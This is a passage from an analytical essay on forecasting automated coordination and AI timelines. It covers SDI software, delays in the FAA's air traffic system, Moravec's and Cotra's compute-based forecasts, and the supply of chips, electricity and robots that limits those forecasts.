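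The organisation running SDI asked nine scientists to advise it on computing for battle management, at $1,000 a day. One was David Parnas, a software engineering specialist who had consulted on other defence projects. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported his resignation in the *New York Times*. Parnas had sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, and he published his case in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

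Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, concludes that nobody would ever have sufficient grounds to trust the system. Programmers learn that a large program is reliable by using it, watching it fail and correcting it. The real use of this program would be in a nuclear attack, which nobody can stage as a test, and engineers could simulate only the attacks they had imagined. Without trust in the system, the United States could not give up deterrence, so there would be no purpose in building the defence.

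DARPA's own plan illustrates the problem with a military radar designed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side owned the same radar and had found a way to defeat it, which was to send four aircraft in together and then split them up in four directions. The computer's track jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all of them. Programmers at home needed several days to reproduce the situation, write a correction and send it to the field, whereas an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour.

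Supporters replied that Parnas was attacking a bad design. The Eastport group, a study group convened by the SDI organisation, argued in 1985 that the software was feasible if many loosely coordinated units each ran a part of the battle. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favoured the programme, similarly argues that if one small computer fails, the others can still command their weapons. Other critics of Parnas pointed to telephone exchanges, which ran reliably on software with tens of millions of lines.

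Decentralisation limits the damage from a single breakdown, but it helps less when every unit relies on the same wrong description of an attack, as every copy of that radar program did. Telephone software is weaker evidence than it seems, because customers test it all day and engineers correct what fails. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific questions, took a view closer to Parnas's, finding a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

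The Clinton administration ended SDI in its original form in 1993 and turned to more limited defences. The Cold War had ended and the sensors and weapons had serious problems of their own, so the decision doesn't prove Parnas's argument right. His argument does show that a programme can complete all its software and still have no date for delegated control, in which case the delay D in the formula from the first section would have no upper limit.

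### The air traffic system that kept receding

The Advanced Automation System was meant to replace the computers, software and workstations of US air traffic controllers in five stages, and later provide the platform for automatic conflict resolution. Li's *Advanced Automation System Problems Need To Be Addressed*, a statement to Congress from its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that the estimated cost rose from $2.5 billion in 1983 to $4.8 billion by 1988, when the Federal Aviation Administration signed the production contract with IBM, and to $5.1 billion by March 1993.

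Eight months into the work on new workstations, the agency and its contractor reported a delay of at least ten months, which they soon raised to thirteen. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* attributes the delay mainly to unresolved requirements and inadequate schedule estimates. The first control centre was supposed to be ready on 4 January 1994, but by July 1990 GAO was giving the date as 4 February 1995.

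In March 1993 the agency and IBM acknowledged another 14 months of delay. This put the workstations about three years behind the 1988 contract, according to GAO, so the first centre would have opened around the beginning of 1997. The opening had been about four and a half years away in July 1990 and was still nearly four years away in March 1993, only about nine months closer after 32 months of work.

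A planner who knew this could have made a better forecast than the official one. At that rate of progress, the work scheduled for the remaining period of nearly four years would have taken well over a decade. This extrapolation is crude, since a project can recover once its requirements settle, but the official schedule assumed that the recovery had already happened.

The size of the delay also depends on which promised date it is measured from. In September 1992, GAO's *Air Traffic Control* put the delays at five years for implementation and six for completion, compared with three years when counted from the 1988 contract. A new contract with new dates can make a project's delay look shorter. Anyone measuring a programme's accuracy should use the first public date, or at least say which date they are using.

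The specification kept changing, which was part of the trouble. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1991) records 63 contract modifications, which added about $242 million to an estimated $3.5 billion. That is only about 7%, but each change to a large program can force engineers to revise and retest parts they thought were finished. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1993) adds that the original plan was too ambitious, that both parties significantly underestimated the technical difficulty, and that the agency's supervision of IBM was weak.

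In 1994 the agency terminated major segments of the contract and divided the rest into smaller projects. Parts of the work survived in those projects, so it is more accurate to say that the original programme was cancelled than that the technology was.

### Dates set by a law and an announcement

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001 set goals for a third of the aircraft in the deep-strike force to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The armed forces missed both goals. They were flying many remotely piloted aircraft by 2010, but these were not replacing the long-range bombers. The X-47B, an experimental unmanned jet for aircraft carriers, first flew in 2011 and never entered service. In 2009 the Pentagon cancelled the Future Combat Systems programme, which had been the Army's main route to robotic combat vehicles.

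The law's targets were for unmanned, remotely controlled technology. Remotely piloted aircraft would have counted, so meeting the targets in full would have provided no evidence about whether machines could coordinate a battle. The targets were also awkward because they were set as shares of a fleet, which the services could have raised by retiring aircraft with crews. The dates gave the armed forces a reason to start projects, but Congress had not derived them from a schedule for any particular aircraft or vehicle.

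Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023, had a much shorter deadline. It was to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using about $500 million a year. The Pentagon chose designs that were largely available already, so the main task was to buy and produce them. Press accounts after the deadline in August 2025 put deliveries in the hundreds, a large shortfall for a two-year forecast. Those counts do not show whether the individual machines work or how well the software bought to coordinate them performs.

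### How late, and why

The table uses the first firm date available for each goal.

| Goal | Date made | Date promised | What happened | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | 1983 | 1992–93 | Cancelled; an easier desert drive succeeded in 2005 | About 12 years |
| Pilot's associate | 1983 | 1993 | Cancelled after producing components | Never completed |
| Naval battle management | 1983 | 1993 | Navy received two planning systems | None, for a narrower system |
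| Speech recognition, 10,000 words | 1983 | 1992 | Goal met or exceeded | None |
| Missile defence (SDI) | 1983 | No firm date | Ended in its original form in 1993 | Can't be measured |
| First centre with new air traffic workstations | 1988 | January 1994 | Major segments terminated in 1994 | About 3 years when last estimated |
| A third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | 2000 | 2010 | Missed | More than 15 years |
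| A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2000 | 2015 | Missed | More than 10 years |
| Replicator, several thousand units | 2023 | August 2025 | Hundreds by the deadline | Number missed; final slip unclear |

Limited computing power contributed to the failures of the 1980s by slowing the early vehicle, but researchers mainly lacked a method that could cope with shadows, curves and dirt together, and the plan had no reliable way to predict when one would be found. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks describes enormous increases in computing power, from many processors working in parallel, as the key to Strategic Computing's technologies. But Roland and Shiman note that computers eventually reached a trillion operations a second, while vision still fell short of the 1983 goals. Carnegie Mellon's later road vehicle ran with a laptop from outside the programme.

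GAO attributed the air traffic programme's problems to requirements, schedules and management. Faster computers would not have helped IBM find out what the controllers wanted. Requirements were even harder to define for SDI, because nobody could specify an attack that an opponent had not yet designed.

A lack of money is a poor explanation for the air traffic delays, because the estimated cost doubled while the schedule slipped. Funding may have mattered more to Strategic Computing, which took a disproportionate share of budget cuts in the mid-1980s after Reagan shielded SDI from them. But the programme still spent about a billion dollars, and its vehicle's worst problems appeared too early for the cuts to explain them. The unmanned fleet goals had a more basic problem, because Congress set a deadline for them before the services had decided what to buy.

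Dependence between parts explains why Strategic Computing could succeed with speech and fail with the vehicle. Suppose a system needs five new components, and each has an 80% chance of being ready on time. If the chances are independent, all five will be ready with probability

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

A planner can be fairly confident about every component and still have only a one-in-three chance of finishing the system on schedule. Real components are not independent, and a common cause such as better chips can help several at once. But the 1983 plan set dates for separate parts of the technology, then planned the applications as though all the parts would be ready at the same time. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed "for want of connection".

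### Programmes that kept their dates

These cases are well known partly because they went wrong. GAO examined the air traffic system repeatedly between 1990 and 1994, and its reports make the delays easy to document. Auditors would have had much less to report about a system that opened on schedule.

The effect on a table like this can be large. Suppose 30 of 100 programmes finish late. If half of the late programmes attract an official inquiry or a book, but only one in twenty of the punctual ones does, a reader will find about 15 late programmes and three or four punctual ones. About 80% of the programmes the reader finds will be late, compared with 30% of all programmes. These proportions are invented, and the true ones may be much worse, but readers can't work them out from the table alone.

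The 1983 plan provides better evidence because it listed its goals before anyone knew the results. It named three applications (a vehicle, a pilot's associate and battle management) and four software abilities (vision, speech, natural language and expert systems). By Roland and Shiman's account, speech and natural language met or exceeded their goals, and battle management succeeded. Vision and general-purpose expert systems were disappointing, and DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's associate. That is three successes out of seven, if battle management is judged generously. The sample is tiny and comes from one agency that deliberately takes risks (Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of its attempts fail), but nobody chose the seven because they had failed.

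Larger programmes have also finished on time. In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 did so in July 1969. The US Navy began developing the Polaris submarine missile in 1956 with a target of about 1963, then moved the target earlier and sent the first armed submarine on patrol in November 1960. Both had exceptional political support and enormous budgets, which few programmes to build coordinating systems can expect.

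These successes fit well with the distinction Roland and Shiman draw between components that exist or are within reach and components that still have to be invented. An agency can schedule a complex system such as Apollo when it needs only the first kind, because more money and engineers can bring a late part back on schedule. They can't do this for a part that still has to be invented. Having the components within reach isn't sufficient, though, since the builders of the air traffic system had ordinary computers and displays and still could not settle what to build.

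Apollo's date was less than nine years away when Kennedy announced it, and the first date for Polaris was about seven years away, so neither was a long-range forecast in the sense used here. The dates for the air traffic contract and Replicator had even shorter ranges and were still wrong. Of the dates in the table, only those for the unmanned fleets and the last years of Strategic Computing were set about ten years ahead or more. The goals among them that were met on time were for speech recognition and for planning aids that left the decisions to a commander.

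## Dates from the growth of computing power

In 1983 DARPA's planners estimated how much computing power their vehicle would need for vision, but they did not base their dates on that estimate. Other forecasters have derived dates from such estimates. They project how much computing power will be available each year and look for the year in which it reaches the amount a capability requires. The method is attractive because computing has become cheaper fairly steadily for a century, whereas nobody can predict when new ideas will come.

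### The crossing

Let R be the amount of computing required, A the amount available now and g the factor by which it grows each year. After t years the amount available is A × gᵗ, which reaches R when

t = log(R/A) / log(g)

Suppose a system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and the largest training run so far used 10²⁷. (A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication.) Closing this thousandfold gap would take log 1,000 / log 5 years, or about 4.3 years, if training runs grow fivefold a year, and about 20 years if they double every two years.

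Nobody knows R to within a factor of ten. If the true requirement is ten times the estimate, the date moves back by 1/log₁₀(g) years, which is 1.4 years at fivefold annual growth and 6.6 years at a doubling every two years. A forecaster who thinks R is between 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ would give a range of 1.4 to 10 years in the first case and 6.6 to 47 years in the second. The forecaster knows equally little about the task in both cases, so a narrow range of years may only reflect fast growth in computing.

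The forecast also depends on how long the growth lasts. Fivefold growth each year for five years would multiply the supply of computing power by about 3,000. If growth then stopped, any requirement above about 3 × 10³⁰ could not be met, and a large part of the forecaster's probability would move from "within ten years" to "much later or never". Whether there will be enough chips and electricity to sustain the growth is a separate question.

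An error in g, by contrast, changes the whole wait proportionally. If growth is fourfold a year instead of fivefold, every wait is 16% longer. That adds about eight months to the 4.3 years above, but nearly three years to the wait for a gap of twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A wrong growth rate therefore shifts long-range forecasts much more than short-range ones.

### Moravec and the retina

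Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, took his requirement from the eye. As Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explains, the retina seems to process about ten images a second and make about a million detections of edges and motion in each. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

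10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 10¹⁴. As a check, he used Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and which he rated at a thirtieth of that figure. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since a third or a three-thousandth would be hard to rule out.

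To estimate the growth rate, Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. That amount had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He chose a cheap machine because he thought nobody would devote a $20 million supercomputer to the work of one person.

He had been making such estimates since the early 1970s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how they changed:

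| When he made the estimate | Operations a second | Machine | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | Ten years, with an effort on the scale of Apollo |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s, for a 1988 book | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

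Between the last two rows, the computing requirement rose tenfold and the budget fell tenfold. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, these changes should have delayed the date by 13 years. The date hardly moved, because Moravec's newer data showed prices falling faster. A forecast date's stability is not a good reason to trust it, since the date can stay the same for a decade while the numbers used to calculate it change a hundredfold.

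The hardware forecasts were impressive. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10¹³ operations a second before 2010. Virginia Tech passed that speed in 2004 by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,600 graphics card that can perform about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second. However, these are simple arithmetic operations done in parallel, while Moravec was counting general instructions.

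Forecasts for robots were much less accurate. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, expected a first generation between about 2000 and 2010 that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals with a billion operations a second. He expected robots that learned by 2020, rehearsed tasks in simulation by 2030, and reasoned by 2040. The computing power for the first generation arrived on time, but in 2004 the company Seegrid was using about a billion operations a second to run carts that found their own way around. Moravec compared the carts' brainpower to a guppy's.

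He expected machine intelligence to lag behind the hardware, with computers capable of 10¹⁴ instructions a second starting to rival human intelligence by 2050 (*Rise of the Robots*), two decades or more after his date for the cheap hardware. In the formula for delegated control, S, the only one of the two dates derived from the crossing, fell in the 2020s, and C fell around 2050.

John McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of the field, had argued that existing computers were already fast enough and that only ideas were missing. Moravec's best evidence against him came from vision. One million instructions a second (1 MIPS) was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS could follow complex patches of grey, and 100 MIPS could follow a road. Robots did begin to drive long distances in the 1990s, once researchers had 100 MIPS available. These tasks seem a better basis for forecasts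 than the retina, because machines had already performed them. But Moravec could extend the series only to 10,000 MIPS, and none of the tasks in it involved coordination.

### From brains to training runs

Modern AI systems learn from data, so forecasters now ask how much computing it takes to train one as well as to run it. A simple way to convert Moravec's figure is to multiply it by the length of a childhood and early adulthood. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives

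10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 10²³ FLOP

That is roughly the amount of computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, which could not do most of what a thirty-year-old can. Neural networks need far more examples than people do, but it is hard to say how many more.

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive. She pictured it as a system able to do almost everything that remote workers do. Her forecast used several estimates, called anchors, of the computation needed to train such a system. For the main anchors, she assumed a network with about the brain's computing power and multiplied that power by the amount of training the network would need. The amount of training depends on how long the network must act before it can find out whether it acted well, which might be seconds, hours or years. Another anchor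 was all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed during evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the resulting distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. At fivefold annual growth, the formula converts 20 orders of magnitude into only about 29 years. Cotra could therefore give transformative AI a 15% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050 while remaining extremely unsure what it would take to build.

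In 2022 she moved the median forward to 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. She had understated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and correcting this brought the date about two years closer at the growth rate she assumed. The most important reason, in her view, was that she no longer required an AI that could do nearly every remote job. She now required one that could do most of the work of AI research, because it would speed up everything else. As with the IQ question in RAND's survey, the date moved partly because the forecast was now for an easier event.

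Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also for Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's distribution for the requirement and changed the growth. He counted "effective compute", which is the product of three things:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

In his model, AI that can do some research tasks speeds up work on algorithms and chips, which produces better AI sooner. The growth factor g therefore changes from year to year, and the crossing comes when the yearly values of log(g) add up to log(R/A).

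Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of it. His best guess was that the second needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. A rough calculation without feedback gave eight years. A more careful simulation of human investment gave 12 years, and adding automation reduced this to five. When he varied the inputs, the median was three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years. His median date for full automation was 2043, compared with 2053 from Cotra's model with the same compute requirement.

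He said that the model ignores delays between developing a system and using it, and that "readily" means firms could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized them. For a power grid or an air force, that amounts to setting the delay D close to zero.

### How fast the inputs have grown

The dates that Cotra and Davidson gave have not arrived, so only their inputs can face a test yet. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, puts the growth they expected in effective compute at 3.6 times a year and the growth that occurred at 10.7 times. Across a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the formula gives 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. (Cotra's own date was later than the first figure implies because she expected spending to slow.)

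Cotra's estimates of company spending and the price of computing were close, but she greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the best program of 2019 needed 44 times less computing than the best of 2012 to reach the same accuracy, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered that rate to about 1.3 because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on a broad ability. The later estimate is 3 times a year, and using it in place of hers shortens the 22 years to 13.

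Her reasoning was sensible, and she said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The retrospective attributes the error to the choice of task. Image recognition had become an easy task, where researchers had already found the simple improvements. Apparent progress on such a task can differ tenfold from progress on a hard one, where plenty of simple improvements remain.

Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, lists Grok-3, released by xAI in February 2025, as the first model it estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. GPT-3 used roughly 10²³ in 2020, so the largest training runs grew by a factor of a little over four each year. Estimates of this annual factor range from 3.6 to about 5. Cotra had expected the computing that a dollar buys to grow by a factor of only 1.3 a year, so most of the increase comes from companies spending more and training for longer.

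Estimates of algorithmic progress vary proportionally more. Davidson estimated in 2023 that efficiency doubles each year, while Epoch AI later found that new training techniques and better data cut the cost of developing a model of a given capability by a factor of three each year. Multiplying the low figures gives growth in effective compute of about 7 times a year, and multiplying the high figures gives 15. A gap of six orders of magnitude would take seven years to close at the low rate and about five at the high one. Disagreement about the growth rate therefore affects near-term forecasts less than disagreement about how much compute is required.

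According to the retrospective, John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch's figures and got a date of 2030. Faster growth explains only part of that change, because Crox also cut the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². He did so after judging that the AI of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research. He admitted that this estimate was hard to ground in data, and it moved the date roughly as much as the growth figures did.

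The retrospective calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. That judgement rests on faster growth in the inputs and on newer forecasts, and 2050 could still turn out to be early if the underlying method fails. The record does show overconfidence, since Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, had noticed that this was because the model treated the growth rates as single numbers, which left almost no uncertainty about how fast the inputs would grow, despite wide uncertainty about how much computing power was required.

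### How much computing does coordination need?

None of these anchors measures what a coordinating system needs to do. The brain is a standard for general human ability, and parts of coordination require far less. Calculating a power grid's area control error takes a few additions and multiplications. No amount of extra computing power would have connected Spain's shunt reactors, because they were switched by hand.

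Other parts can need far more computing power than a brain, depending on how the program is written. If checking one assignment of weapons to targets takes 1,000 operations, a computer with Moravec's 10¹³ operations a second can check all 10¹⁰ assignments of ten weapons to ten targets in one second. With 20 weapons and 20 targets, there are about 10²⁶ assignments, and the same computer would need about 300 million years. Each further weapon multiplies the work by at least 20, so even if computing power doubled every year, this method could handle only one more weapon about every four years. But if each target needs exactly one weapon and the values of the pairings add up, a standard algorithm finds the best assignment in a number of steps proportional to 20³, or 8,000. Real battles fall somewhere between these cases. The computing power required can differ by more than 20 orders of magnitude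 depending on the method, a range as wide as Cotra's whole distribution.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, made a broader version of this objection. He distrusted biological anchors altogether and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, just as nobody in 1900 could have predicted the date of the first aeroplane by extrapolation. The retrospective replies that this has not happened and that progress since 2020 has followed effective compute.

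Defenders of the method can also argue that the anchors give an upper limit on the date. A system that could do all cognitive work could also plan a convoy or write a better dispatch program, so the methods for coordination should be ready no later than general AI. This is a reasonable argument about C, but it doesn't help date a narrow system that might arrive decades earlier. It also doesn't answer Parnas's objection to missile defence, that no one would be able to test the result.

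A better reply is to measure progress on the task itself. Grid operators choose which power stations to run by solving mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems that include yes-or-no decisions. Between 1996 and 2017, the time the best commercial software took to solve a standard set of these problems on unchanged hardware halved every 13 months. Cotra cited this as background to her forecast of algorithmic progress, but for a grid it is more relevant than any comparison with the brain. Similarly, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts general AI, now estimates the required compute from measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete.

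### How far a trend carries

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much computing a system needs would have to extrapolate the future supply of computing. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested such extrapolation on the past costs of 53 technologies. They fitted trends to the data available at earlier dates and compared the resulting forecasts with actual later costs.

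Their model treats progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, plus a random shock that never gets undone. In the simplest version, a forecaster who estimates the constant from n past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead will have a typical error of

σ × √(τ + τ²/n)

where σ is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term comes from the shocks still to come. The second comes from having misjudged the trend, a mistake that repeats every year, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

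In an invented example with ten years of data and yearly shocks of 0.2 orders of magnitude, the typical forecast error is 0.55 orders (a factor of 3.5) five years ahead and 1.55 orders (a factor of 35) twenty years ahead. If computing grows fivefold a year, even the twenty-year error shifts the predicted crossing date by only about two years. Ordinary scatter around a steady trend is therefore too small to explain a mistake like Cotra's. She had the wrong growth rate from the start, and the formula doesn't cover errors from measuring a trend on the wrong task.

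Forecasts can also use Wright's law, which ties falling costs to the total number of units produced instead of to time. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a finding that Wright's law forecasts slightly better than a steady exponential trend, and that errors under such laws grow at an increasing rate as forecasts look further ahead. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement on a date adds little evidence that the date is right.

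All this concerns the price of computing, but the date when AI systems reach a given level of computing power also depends on how much computing people buy. Computers became far cheaper between the 1950s and about 1990, yet Moravec recalled that the machines available to AI researchers stayed at around 1 MIPS for some 35 years. By the mid-1980s, laboratories were buying the same power in a workstation for tens of thousands of dollars instead of a million. In the 2020s, companies spent so much that the computing used in training runs grew far faster than prices fell. Even with perfect price predictions, a forecast based on price alone would have given dates that were too early in the first period and too late in the second.

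## Chips, electricity and materials as limits

Anyone who extrapolates computing power assumes that somebody will make the chips and find the electricity to run them. To check this, a forecaster can estimate the largest training run that each input would allow and take the smallest answer:

C_max = min(C_power, C_packaging, C_memory, C_data)

If electricity allows a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and chip output allows 9 × 10²⁹, doubling chip output does not make a larger run possible. Packaging and memory are separate terms in the estimate because an AI chip combines a processor with stacks of fast memory, which a factory must join through advanced packaging. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity therefore limits the supply of finished chips.

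### The limits for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, when they would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The study assumed that no company could put more than about 10% to 40% of the available power or chips into a single run, and that a run would last two to nine months.

| Input | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP | Supply assumed |
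|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 to 5 GW |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 GW |
| Chips (packaging and memory) | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Networks like those of 2024 |

The range for data is the widest. A token is a fragment of text, typically a little shorter than a word. By a common rule, a model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With D tokens the compute is therefore

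C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D²

so a fiftyfold uncertainty about the data becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty about the run. The last row reflects the fact that training proceeds in batches, each of which has to finish before the next begins, so beyond some point extra chips can't shorten a run.

Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible, and that power would likely be the first limit and chips the second. Its model repeatedly drew all its inputs at random and linked some of them, because investors who pay for more chips will probably pay for more power too.

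### From megawatts to training compute

How much electricity limits AI training depends on how much computation each megawatt can support. Epoch AI gives figures for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips in 72 days. Each chip needed 1,700 W at peak, including its share of networking and cooling, and could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 72 × 86,400 ≈ 10²⁶ operations. The run took 4 × 10²⁵, so they achieved about 40% of their theoretical speed.

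The same conversion works for a whole site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW. That figure excludes cooling, for which Epoch AI adds about 20% at Amazon's sites.

1. Total power: 1,037 MW × 1.2 ≈ 1,244 MW.
2. Chips: 1,244 MW ÷ 1,700 W ≈ 732,000 H100s.
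3. Actual speed: 732,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second.
4. A run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds: about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, so the second step only converts their computing power into H100s. The result is close to a separate estimate by Epoch AI that the site would reach the equivalent of 820,000 H100s in June 2026.

The result is only an eightieth of the 2030 figure, but Epoch AI expected each megawatt to support more training computation by then. Compared with Llama's run, it assumed a fourfold gain from more efficient chips, a twofold gain from less precise arithmetic and a threefold gain from longer runs. Longer runs save no energy, since they only spread the work over seven months. With all three gains, New Carlisle could support a run of about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW.

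The factor of four came from efficiency growing 28% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* now puts the growth at roughly 40%, which would cut the 6 GW to between 3 and 4 GW. A later white paper that Epoch AI wrote with EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, still expected the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW. More efficient chips have not so far reduced the demand for power, because companies buy so many more of them.

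### Electricity since 2024

A single campus reached the low end of the forecast range about three years early. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity for one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Growth from New Carlisle to Fairwater would be slower, doubling about every 16 months, though the list omits projects not yet under construction.

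National totals have also grown faster than the study projected. It expected American AI data centres to reach about 30 GW in 2030. Epoch AI calculated from sales that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would already need about 30 GW. Its *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which very roughly puts the American share above 20 GW. These figures assume that all the chips are running, and nobody has metered the actual power use.

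Connecting new sites to the grid is harder. According to the 2024 study, a transmission line takes about ten years, a new power station waits five years on average to be connected, and a transformer takes up to two years to be delivered. Some developers are trying to avoid the wait. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts that would generate their own power off the grid. But there are queues for power equipment too. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that much of Google's current capital spending goes on deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

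Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, warns that an announced data centre is only a claim on power, land and permission, and that nobody knows which constraint will determine how much of it gets built. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building programme, would exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was running at the time. By November the main site, at Abilene in Texas, had reached about 0.8 GW, which is fast for a construction project but less than a tenth of the capacity projected for 2029.

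### The memory shortage

Packaging capacity grew faster than the study assumed. The study allowed for growth of 30% to 100% a year. According to the figures Epoch AI uses, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that packages most of these chips, increased its monthly capacity nearly fivefold in two years, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory replaced it during 2025. All three major memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. The four largest American chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and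 memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. They used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor wafers, so they could still get more of those by outbidding phone makers, but there is no similar reserve of memory.

On this evidence, chips became scarce before electricity did, the reverse of the order Epoch AI thought likely in its 2024 study. Epoch AI made most of these estimates itself, so they are a weaker test of that study than an outsider's figures would be.

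The supply of new chips is also growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs has. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. If their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise by a factor of 1.6 a year and reach 100% in about three years. Chip production would then have to speed up for the trend to continue, and Epoch AI already puts capital spending on AI near $1 trillion a year. If growth in training compute instead slowed to 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold gap in compute would take 7.5 years to close, compared with five years at fourfold growth.

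Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, still judges that the main trends can continue until 2030, but lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not. A war over Taiwan would be a much larger shock than any in the table, since TSMC also makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors. The study's growth rates for chip output don't account for such a war.

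### Machines to direct

A coordinating system also needs machines that can carry out its instructions, and forecasts based on computing power don't account for them. Generators and airliners already exist, but power grids and aviation may still need sensors, radios or automatic switches for equipment such as Spain's shunt reactors. Installing such hardware across a national grid takes years, even if the software is finished.

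For robots, most of the machines don't exist yet. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of which were vacuum cleaners. They then apply the bottleneck calculation to parts. Each humanoid in their design needs six planetary reducers, which are gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force, and the world makes about three million a year. That caps production at

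3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

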